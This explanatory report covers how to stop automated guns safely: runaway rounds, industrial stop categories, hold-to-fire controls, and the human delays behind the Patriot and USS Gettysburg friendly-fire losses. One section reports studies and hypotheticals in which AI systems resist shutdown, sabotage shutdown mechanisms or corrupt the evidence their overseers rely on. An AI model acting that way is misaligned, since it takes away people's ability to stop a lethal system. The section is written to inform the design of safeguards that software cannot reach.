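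| Motors with a separate power supply | 2.5 | 188 |

After a radio order that shut off only the drive, the gun could therefore fire about 26 more rounds. If an operator takes two seconds to react, it fires 150 in that time. Engineers can prevent a couple of dozen shots by cutting the firing voltage directly, which is worth doing, but that can't make up for a slow decision.

Some guns are designed to fire extra rounds after a stop. The M134 minigun, a smaller six-barrelled weapon that the US Navy also mounts on ships, keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger until all six barrels are empty, according to NavWeaps. The drive takes a quarter of a second to stop. If the gun slowed evenly from 3,000 rounds a minute, it would fire about six rounds in that time, or one for each barrel.

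### Faults that a switch cannot end

The minigun empties its barrels to prevent cook-off, in which a hot chamber ignites a round without the firing mechanism. Long bursts heat the barrels, and if the gun then stops with a live round in a chamber, the heat may set off the propellant some time later, even with the electricity switched off.

Clearing the chambers helps. The aircraft version of the M61A1 can hold its bolts back so that the gun ejects the remaining rounds unfired. *MIL-G-85103B(AS)*, a specification for another American aircraft gun, requires "reverse clearing", in which the barrels turn backwards to remove live rounds, and a brake that helps stop the gun after a burst and keeps it from turning until the next one. If a gun is aimed at a friendly aircraft by mistake, ejecting the remaining rounds is better than firing another half-dozen at it.

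The crew can't simply reload the ejected rounds. The U.S. Army's *Aviation Unit Maintenance Manual for Armament Subsystems, Helicopter* (1981) forbids it for a 20 mm helicopter gun. Loading a round into the chamber can loosen the projectile in its case and break the waterproof seal. Contamination may then reach the primer or propellant and cause a hangfire, a delay between the firing signal and the shot. A round that hangs fire can go off even after somebody has pressed the stop button.

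A machine gun such as the M240 on the Bullfrog turret uses gas from each shot to load the next. When the trigger is released, a catch called the sear is supposed to hold the bolt back. If a worn sear fails to catch it, the gun "runs away" and keeps firing until the belt runs out. A soldier beside the gun can break the belt by hand, but an unattended turret needs a mechanical device to do this, because cutting its electrical power may stop the aiming motors but not the gun. Phalanx is better in this respect because it can't feed itself ammunition without its drive.

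No control on the gun can affect rounds already in the air. *MIL-G-85103B(AS)* requires a muzzle velocity of 1,050 metres a second. At that speed, a round would take 1.9 seconds to cover two kilometres, and longer in practice because air resistance slows it. A gun firing 75 rounds a second would have at least 143 rounds in flight over that distance. The person who pressed the button might hear the gun stop and then see its rounds keep hitting an aircraft for about two seconds. At 500 metres, about 36 rounds would still be in flight.

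### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Factories have dealt with badly timed power cuts for much longer than armies have had automated guns. Two international standards set out how their machines should stop. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops. It requires a function that a person can start with "a single human action", Perez notes, and that overrides everything else the machine is doing. Resetting the button must not restart the machine by itself. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

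| Category | What happens | Possible use on a gun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Firing circuit |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under power, then power goes off | Mount, after a dangerous fault |
| 2 | The machine comes to rest and keeps its power | Temporary pause, with the radar still tracking |

An emergency stop under ISO 13850 must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 isn't enough, because a machine that still has power may start moving again. The standards were written for industrial machinery, so the last column is only a suggestion of how their categories could apply to a gun.

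Category 0 suits the firing circuit because losing its voltage makes the gun safer. The mount is harder to stop. Phalanx weighs 6,169 kilograms, according to General Dynamics, and can turn at about 115 degrees a second. Its motors can slow the turning part, but if they lose power and no brake engages, momentum keeps it turning. If it took half a second to stop from that speed, it would swing through another 29 degrees, and any rounds it was still firing would spread across that arc.

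A gun mount may need power even when it isn't moving. On a rolling ship, motors hold the barrels in place. Without the motors or a brake, the barrels could drift until they pointed at the ship's own deck or a nearby vessel, and a round that cooked off would go wherever they pointed. Cutting the power would also shut down the radar if it shared the supply, leaving the crew less able to see what the gun had been shooting at.

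Shutting down a machine can cause a disaster even when each step of the shutdown is sensible on its own. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without help from the air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, so they slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

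Gun mounts can use a brake that electrical power holds open and a spring closes if the power fails. A Category 1 stop gives the motors a moment to slow the mount before the brake closes.

A controlled stop can fail too, because the motor or gearbox meant to slow the mount may be the part that has broken. At Lohatlha, the broken connection was in the traverse mechanism. The power should therefore go off after a short, fixed time even if the mount is still moving. Fixed end-stops would still be useful as a last barrier.

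### Controls that stop the gun when released

Most guns stop firing when a person lets go of the trigger. An automated gun can work the same way if it has a hold-to-fire control. The operator holds down a switch to allow firing, while the software aims and chooses when to shoot. Letting go ends the burst without the operator having to spend time finding and reaching for a stop button.

If the gun fires only while the operator holds down a switch, it stops when the operator faints, runs away or drops the handset. But a frightened operator may clench the switch instead of releasing it, which would keep the gun firing. Makers of industrial robots solve this problem with a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard.

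A hold-to-fire switch would be tiring to use through a long watch, and a crew might tape it down. It makes more sense during the few minutes when the crew expects an attack, or while friendly aircraft are nearby. Because the gun needs continuous human permission, it can't protect the ship from a missile that arrives when nobody is holding the switch. This makes the arrangement closer to manual mode than to automatic.

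A remote gun needs to receive that permission over its data link. The turret has to receive a repeated signal that the operator is still holding the switch, and it should treat the loss of that signal as a release. Railways adopted a similar rule in the nineteenth century. Crews warned approaching trains with detonators, small explosive charges that went off under the wheels. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required drivers to treat the absence of any signal after the explosion as a danger signal.

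Marshall and Everson made the opposite choice for their drones, which kept flying if the kill switch lost its radio link or its own power. Otherwise, a drone would have crashed every time the signal dropped out. That is reasonable for a drone under test, especially as it still had its ordinary controls. Stopping a gun doesn't cause a crash, so ending the burst is the safest response for people nearby. But it could be the worst response for people under attack, and it would give an enemy a strong reason to jam the link.

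How long to wait before declaring the link lost is a compromise. The drone system turned off a warning light on the ground station after 15 missed signals, or 2.25 seconds. If Bullfrog waited that long before stopping, it could fire 32 more rounds. Stopping after one missed signal would reduce this to two rounds, but the drop-outs in the Army's field test would have interrupted the gun several times.

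A well-designed remote gun that lost its link to the operator would quickly stop firing, keep its barrels pointed in a safe direction and continue tracking targets. A person on the spot could take over until the link returned. The gun should then require a new order before firing, since the old order's target may have turned out to be friendly.

Restarting automated guns needs as much care as stopping them. With Marshall and Everson's controls, an operator who wanted to revive only some disabled drones had to use a "revive-all" switch, which briefly restored power to every drone. A similar control for a group of Bullfrogs could let a faulty gun fire 14 rounds in a second.

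The gun must also verify who sent the order. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. An enemy could forge a stop order to disarm a turret without damaging it. A radio command therefore needs a password, but a button on the turret doesn't, because anyone close enough to press it is also close enough to be hurt.

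### What "cease fire" and "hold fire" mean

The person who sees that a gun is firing at a friendly aircraft may not be the person at its controls. The order then has to travel by voice, and its exact wording matters. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) lists short radio phrases that the American armed services share. Four of them tell somebody to stop shooting:

| Order | What it requires |
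|---|---|
| Cease fire | Stop firing and don't open fire, but keep tracking. Missiles already in flight continue. |
| Hold fire | An emergency order to stop firing at a named target and destroy any missiles in flight. |
| Cease engagement | Air defence units stop acting against a named target. |
| Check fire | Pause firing immediately. Resuming may require coordination. |

In air defence, "hold fire" is a more drastic order than "cease fire", though it sounds milder because in ordinary English it can mean waiting before the first shot. The difference matters for a missile that can destroy itself on command, but a gun crew can't recall or destroy a shell. For a gun, the practical difference is that "hold fire" applies to one target and "cease fire" to all of them.

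None of the four definitions mentions cutting the power. Under "cease fire", the crew must keep tracking, so the radar has to stay on. The order is closest to a category 2 stop in the industrial standards. If a gun is out of control, its crew needs a separate instruction to press the emergency stop.

A spoken order also adds a second person's reaction time. Saying "cease fire" takes roughly half a second. If the operator who hears it needs the 0.55 seconds that people took to choose between two buttons, Phalanx fires about 79 rounds between the start of the order and the press. In the U.S. Marine Corps list, the reply "roger" means that the message arrived and does not indicate compliance. Crews can also miss or ignore the order, as happened on the American cruiser Gettysburg.

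### A pause that is easy to undo

Operators may hesitate to use an emergency stop because they know how long it will take to get the machine running again. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops for this reason and let a doubtful process continue. Herrmann proposes an additional control that pauses an automated system for a limited time while keeping it active in the background and ready to resume.

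Herrmann's example is the automatic braking in a lorry. When a car joins the motorway just in front, the system may brake unnecessarily. Some drivers switch it off at junctions to prevent this, then forget to switch it on again. A pause button would turn the braking off for a preset time, then turn it back on and notify the driver.

The frigate Stark, whose Phalanx was left in standby, is a parallel case. A pause control would also make a mistaken stop less dangerous. If the gun kept tracking a missile during the pause, it could fire again almost as soon as the operator allowed it, without the roughly three seconds Phalanx needs to start from the beginning.

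The proposal lacks experimental support. Herrmann gives no figures for how often people avoid emergency stops, and derives the types of intervention from theory. A gun crew might plausibly stop a doubtful burst sooner if stopping caused little disruption, but someone would have to test crews with both controls to find out.

Automatic resumption is also much riskier on a gun than on a lorry. If the friendly aircraft is still in range when the pause ends, the gun may shoot at it again. A better version would sound an alarm as the pause ran out and wait for a person to confirm. Alternatively, the gun could resume its defence against everything except the contact the operator had refused, provided its radar hadn't confused that contact with another in the meantime.

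A pause can't replace the emergency stop because it relies on the gun's software to stop the firing and keep it stopped, so it is useless if that software has failed. The two buttons should look and feel different enough that a frightened operator doesn't press the wrong one.

### Whether a learning system might resist

Everything so far assumes that the gun's software has no tendency to interfere with the stop. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that this may not hold for weapons that use machine learning, because a system that pursues a goal may treat an order to shut down as an obstacle to that goal. In their hypothetical example, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a situation has calmed down, but the unit disregards the recall because its objective is to "defend at all costs".

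They offer no experiment with a weapon, but others have found similar behaviour in language models. Perez summarises a study by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions meant to take priority over a user's requests.

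Those tests put models in situations designed to provoke resistance. In other tests, which used realistic and harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour measured. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a weapon would disobey.

The argument also doesn't apply to every automated gun. Phalanx compares a contact's course and speed with fixed limits. It has no plan that a stop would interrupt and no way to work out how to prevent one. An anti-drone turret may use software that only recognises drones in a camera picture, and that software can't plan or work out how to prevent a stop either. The risk is more serious if a military puts a planning agent in charge of a turret and gives the agent access to the turret's settings.

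The natural reply is to put the stop where the software can't reach it. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until another program carries it out, so people can block it at that point whatever the model produces. On a gun, the block can be a relay in the firing circuit. The software can still aim and send an order to fire, but the round won't fire without a voltage at the firing pin. This is a strong reply, and it works equally well against a badly written program with no goals.

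An emergency stop relay works only if it is independent of the main computer. On some machines the red button sends a message to the main computer, which then has to stop itself. Separate safety computers can be compromised too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A simple relay or the software-free logic of the M197's controls would give an attacker, or a planning agent, far fewer ways to interfere.

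A relay is a weaker safeguard when the operator is in another town, because software that controls the data link could delay or drop the order to open the relay. A relay that opens when the link is lost would deal with this, but it would make the gun easier to disable by jamming the link. One relay also stops only one gun. If the same software directs several turrets, it may pass the target to the next one, so the operator needs a way to stop them all. The Army's drone controls had a "kill-all" switch for when the operator couldn't tell which drone was at fault.

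The relay also does nothing until somebody decides to use it. Perez warns that a capable system could corrupt the evidence people use to make that decision. Even without deception, the evidence can be wrong. If a gun's software has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile, the operator's screen will probably show a missile, and the operator will have little reason to reach for the switch.

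## Why supervisors intervene late or not at all

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews twice saw an enemy missile on their screens when there was none. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the first case, it had misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile. In the second, it was tracking radar interference, and the missile it launched hit a US Navy F-18 flying nearby. The two accidents killed three people.

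*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account of both. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned the Army in a 1992 paper against relying on the system's automatic mode, so he is not a neutral witness. But a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

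Patriot fires missiles, and so did the cruiser Gettysburg when it shot down an American jet in 2024. The timings from these cases don't apply to guns, because a missile usually takes longer to arrive than a shell and a crew can sometimes abort it in flight. But the crews failed to question their targets before launch, so the reasons for that failure are also relevant to guns.

### What the Patriot crews saw

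Patriot has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and Hawley found its rules too "brittle" to handle ambiguous contacts reliably.

The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident in Patriot and then cut the training and experience level of its crews.

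In 2003, the Patriot system classified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew took this to mean that their battery was under attack, and the rules allowed them to engage in self-defence. They acted as they had been trained to. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment.

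Hawley does not say how long the crew had to decide. The closest he comes is quoting Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Long quiet watches

Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to make a crew alert at the right moment. Hawley answered that people can't stay highly alert for long when nothing unusual happens. Watching is tiring and stressful. Automation can also make it harder, because the operator has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to check.

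Lapses in attention are a worse problem with an automated gun because the operator has so little time to intervene. As little as 12 seconds may pass between a Phalanx detecting a target and firing its first round, so an operator who looks away for 15 seconds could miss the entire chance to refuse the target.

Hawley bases his view on experience and earlier research, but gives no figure for how quickly attention fades. The driving experiments give a rough idea of the resulting delay: drivers whose eyes had been closed took control more than a second later than others.

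An alarm that sounds when the radar detects something would bring a bored operator's attention back to the screen. It would help less if the gun had chosen the wrong target, because the alarm would probably also make the operator more convinced that the missile on the screen was real.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission matter more for a gun in automatic mode, because it keeps firing unless the operator stops it.

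Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They practised five times, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft from partly obscured pictures.

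After most answers, an adviser offered a second opinion. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its advice would be right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

In a study of 9,000 people, those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. If this pattern holds for weapons, a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. But the study measured general familiarity with AI, not knowledge of how a particular gun fails. Very few participants had detailed knowledge even of AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

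That last figure comes from a follow-up in which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the civilians. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4%.

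To measure automation bias itself, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The civilians switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. That total is close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice was good. If it does, the civilians accepted much more than 9% of the bad advice.

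Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between the groups, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets resisted the adviser because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two possible answers, so they had good reason to take advice.

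This would still be useful to know, because it would mean that operators need an independent way to identify targets and that warning them about overtrusting machines is a poor substitute. A Phalanx operator looking at a radar contact may have no independent way to identify it and, unlike the participants, could die as a result of a wrong answer.

More reliable automation can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. After a gun has worked perfectly for years, its operators may therefore be at their least watchful when it fails.

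### Confusion about the mode

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers in standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

A battery reported a ballistic missile, but it was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near where the ballistic missile should have been and homed in on an F-18 instead.

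The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The new procedure had made this easy to do, because the effect of one setting now depended on another:

| Engagement mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

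While the launchers are in standby, the two modes have the same result. Nothing reminds the crew which mode is on until somebody readies a launcher, and by then a mistake may be fatal.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after the launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18, since they had fired at what the system had identified as a ballistic missile.

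Crews can make the same mistake with a gun. Some keep Phalanx in standby to prevent accidental firing, as the frigate Stark did in 1987. If a crew then switches the gun to automatic just to get it ready, they also permit it to fire at the next contact that passes its tests. An operator firing by hand at a boat could also forget that the newest Phalanx can still engage missiles automatically.

One remedy would be to have the gun always leave standby in manual mode. The crew would then have to select automatic mode separately, and a large light could show that the gun could fire without approval. The extra step might take a second or two, which would matter if a missile was already close, but not on the many occasions when the crew was only preparing.

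### Losing the overall picture

An operator who has been watching a machine work may know what it is doing now but not what is going on around it. Hawley describes evidence that such operators take longer to notice something abnormal and to take back control. They first have to work out which aircraft are nearby, who they belong to and what the machine has already done. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness.

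The crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg were busy when they mistook a returning jet for an anti-ship missile shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024. The cruiser was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose F/A-18 Super Hornets were coming in to land. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the ships with drones and missiles, sooner than the Americans had expected.

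The cruiser fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on a Navy investigation released in December 2025. The two airmen in the first jet saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another Super Hornet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

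Several sources of information had failed before the launch. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports frequent faults in the ship's IFF equipment. Link 16, a data network that American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier.

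The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, and this may have done more harm than the fault itself. A crew that knows its IFF is broken can disregard the lack of a friendly reply, but a crew that thinks it is working will see that as evidence that the aircraft is an enemy. A status light for the IFF could therefore prevent some mistakes that a better stop button would not.

### Five minutes without a stop order

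The strike group's staff saw the first sign of trouble at 11:25, when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ships had been treating as an enemy missile. Then somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The watch captain seems to have been on the strike group's staff and not aboard the cruiser. TWZ reports the cruiser's crew also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, but does not identify who made them.

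An early stop order might have protected the second jet. According to TWZ, its crew saw the first missile explode and then saw another leave the cruiser, so there was a gap between the two, probably of less than a minute, in which to give the order. Both missiles had finished their flights long before the end of the five minutes.

Slow reactions can't explain a delay of that length, because even a badly surprised person usually reacts within seconds, and here several people had information that something was wrong. The investigation found that the cruiser's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking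 up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. One official on the group's staff complained that they never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. People who rarely work together are less likely to know whose job it is to call a stop, or to recognise the voice of the person calling it.

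### Reluctance to overrule the machine

An operator who suspects a mistake may still be right to hesitate before stopping the gun. Suppose a gun picks the wrong target once in every 100 engagements. Its operator notices nine out of ten wrong targets, but also doubts one in 20 of the right ones. In 1,000 engagements, the operator would doubt about nine wrong targets and 50 right ones, so any given doubt would probably be mistaken.

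The calculation depends heavily on the gun's error rate. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war. If the same operator had supervised those engagements, about four out of five doubts would have been correct. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system without question, so they had no reason to think their own doubts were likely to be correct.

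Fear of blame can also discourage people from stopping a gun. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than an equally harmful action. In automatic mode, the gun fires unless someone stops it, so this gives operators a reason to let it fire. If an operator presses the stop button and a missile then hits the ship, it will be clear who pressed it. Punishing an officer for failing to stop an engagement, as the Army board recommended after the F-18 accident, would have had the opposite effect.

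These explanations are plausible for gun crews, but they don't show how many seconds hesitation adds. To measure that, researchers would have to put trained crews under a simulated attack, include some wrong targets and attach serious consequences to a mistaken stop. Kahn and colleagues note that there is still little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

Encouraging crews to overrule the machine whenever they feel uneasy would also be a mistake. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. Hawley warns that operators who distrust automation too much could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack that the machine would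 have handled.

### What training can do

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated, because the person at the console has the authority to stop it but doesn't know enough to tell when to. This may still qualify as human control under official policy. Hawley complains that the military's requirement for "positive human control" has often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

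He thinks much of the fault lay in how the Army trained its Patriot crews. Before 2003, training consisted largely of rote drills, and a crew that could complete them was considered ready for duty. This produced operators who were brittle, much like the software, because they could handle only the situations they had practised.

Hawley wants crews to learn from the start that the system makes mistakes, and to build trust through experience of when it works and when it doesn't. Instructors should, in his view, give them hard cases that the drills don't cover. Crews also need to stay in hands-on jobs long enough to become good at them, but the Army's normal practice of moving people between posts prevents this. He also wants developers to test new systems with real operators while the design can still be changed.

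The Army adopted part of this. It added more oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question the system's identification of a target. But it did not substantially lengthen the training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

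A gun crew could train this way in a simulator that sometimes shows a friendly aircraft as a missile, without warning. The crew would practise both stopping the gun and letting it fire. Practice should make them faster, as it did the drivers in the takeover experiments. Learning to recognise a wrong target would probably take much longer, and Hawley points out that the extreme situations in which skill matters most are hard to simulate.

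He was not confident that even good training is enough. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he called reliable supervision of it an unreasonable expectation in many respects. His two positions are compatible if training makes late stops less common without making supervision dependable. A designer who accepts this should still pay for the training, but not rely on the operator as the only protection against firing at the wrong target.

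### Patriot and Aegis compared

The Gettysburg and the Vincennes both used Aegis, the US Navy's system for connecting a warship's radar, computers and weapons. Like Patriot, Aegis can engage targets automatically, but its crews can decide in advance how much it may do by itself against different kinds of threat. Patriot's automatic mode is closer to all or nothing. Hawley criticises it for having few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement without halting it.

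Aegis gives people more ways to stay involved than Patriot does. An Aegis crew can let the system respond immediately to a low, fast missile but still make the decisions about aircraft themselves. In 2003, commanders who wanted more control over Patriot in automatic mode had to improvise by putting the launchers in standby, and that contributed to the loss of the F-18.

But the Aegis accidents happened despite more human involvement. The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, a decision the Navy's investigation called "neither responsible nor prudent". People on the Vincennes rejected correct information from the machine, while the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification. A handful of accidents can't show which system is safer, especially when we don't know how many correct decisions each crew made. They do show that a person who approves each shot needs reliable information just as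 much as one who can only veto it.

The two services also responded differently. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get that approval. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. The Navy let its ships keep firing. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including IFF problems found across the fleet, and had started 15 training initiatives.

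### From missiles to guns

A gun leaves much less time for confusion like that after the Gettysburg's first launch. If a Phalanx had opened fire instead, it would have emptied its magazine in about 21 seconds, and no stop order came for more than four and a half minutes after that. The radio call from the aircraft would probably also have come too late. The Super Hornet's crew had time to watch the missile, discuss it and eject, but shells from a Phalanx cover two kilometres in roughly two seconds.

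A late order to cease fire also achieves less with a gun, because nobody can abort a shell in flight. A crew that discovers its mistake after the first burst can save only what later rounds would have hit.

The Gettysburg's crew also had equipment for identifying aircraft, although it was faulty. Phalanx has no such equipment, so if the people in the combat information centre wrongly believe that every friendly jet has landed, the gun's operator will believe it too. The most useful time to correct that belief is before anyone switches the gun to automatic.

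## Approval, veto or delay, and the cost of a wrong stop

Supervisors sometimes respond late or not at all, so a designer has to choose what the gun does in the meantime. It can hold fire until someone approves. It can signal that it is about to fire, then do so unless someone refuses in time. Or it can fire as soon as it has a target, so that people can stop it only after it has started. A distracted operator lets a missile through under the first design and lets a mistaken burst go ahead under the other two, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse and how often each would happen.

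### The three designs on the scale of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for how people and computers share decisions. The gun designs fall in the middle of the scale, between level 1, where the person does everything, and level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

| Design | Level | What the computer does | If nobody responds |
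|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person agrees | The gun doesn't fire |
| Veto | 6 | Gives the person a limited time to refuse, then acts | The gun fires when the time runs out |
| Stop only | 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The gun fires until it has finished with the target, reaches a limit or runs out of ammunition |

On a gun, the limited time at level 6 is the veto window. Phalanx is at level 5 in manual mode and can be at level 6 or 7 in automatic mode, depending on the missile. If the radar detects a contact far away and the operator can see that the gun is about to engage it, the operator has time to veto. If the contact first appears close to the ship, the gun may open fire about three seconds later. A person who needs 2.25 seconds to respond, the average for drivers in an urgent situation, would barely have time to veto.

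The scale also has no separate level for an action that somebody can interrupt halfway, which matters for a gun that can fire for 20 seconds. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such scales predict human performance well enough to guide design. For example, a gun that allows 30 seconds for a veto and one that allows half a second are both at level 6, but only the first gives a person a real chance to refuse.

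### Approval and veto in experiments

The most relevant experiment used simulated drones. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had each participant supervise four armed aircraft with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. Orders changed during the session, and some targets became forbidden. At three of the four levels of automation, the operator had to order the aircraft to arm and fire at each target. At the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself, but up to 30 seconds beforehand it showed a box that let the operator veto the action.

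Aircraft spent less time waiting for the operator's attention under the veto design than under any other, although two of the three comparisons fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But operators with the veto design destroyed more targets that they should have left alone, probably because the computer attacked when they forgot a change of orders. Under the other designs, forgetting a target left an aircraft circling.

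Mitchell and colleagues also found that most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, happened because the operator hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention. A gun that needs a person's approval may likewise wait because the operator hasn't noticed the request.

The experiment had only 12 participants, three at each level, so one careless person could have changed the result. It also didn't test approval in the strict sense, because the computer never proposed a shot for the operator to accept. Two other experiments compared approval with veto, and their results disagree. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that people controlling several simulated vehicles did clearly better with approval than with a veto or manual control. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation* describes a similar comparison in an unmanned aircraft simulator,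 with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither, and reports no significant differences.

None of these experiments involved a gun with only a few seconds to act. They support the modest conclusion that a veto saves the operator work, but the gun fires if the operator forgets to use it. How often a trained gun crew would forget is unknown.

### Why crews don't approve every burst

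Some writers want human approval for all weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that in high-risk uses such as autonomous weapons, a person should make the final decision and the machine should only support them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, consider control of individual machine actions micromanagement. They would rather have commanders set the purpose and constraints and leave execution to the machine, as commanders do with trusted subordinates.

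For a last-ditch gun, the arithmetic supports Hepworth and colleagues, at least once firing has begun. In 1987, Phalanx engaged missiles within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet, the French anti-ship missile that hit the frigate Stark, flies at about 600 miles an hour and covers a mile in six seconds. At its current rate, Phalanx can fire 450 rounds in that time. If it had to fire in bursts of 50, and an operator took one second to approve each burst, it would complete three bursts, or 150 rounds, before the missile arrived.

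Several missiles at once would make this worse. An operator who needed 2.25 seconds to approve each target would take nine seconds to approve four, and by then all four could have crossed the last mile.

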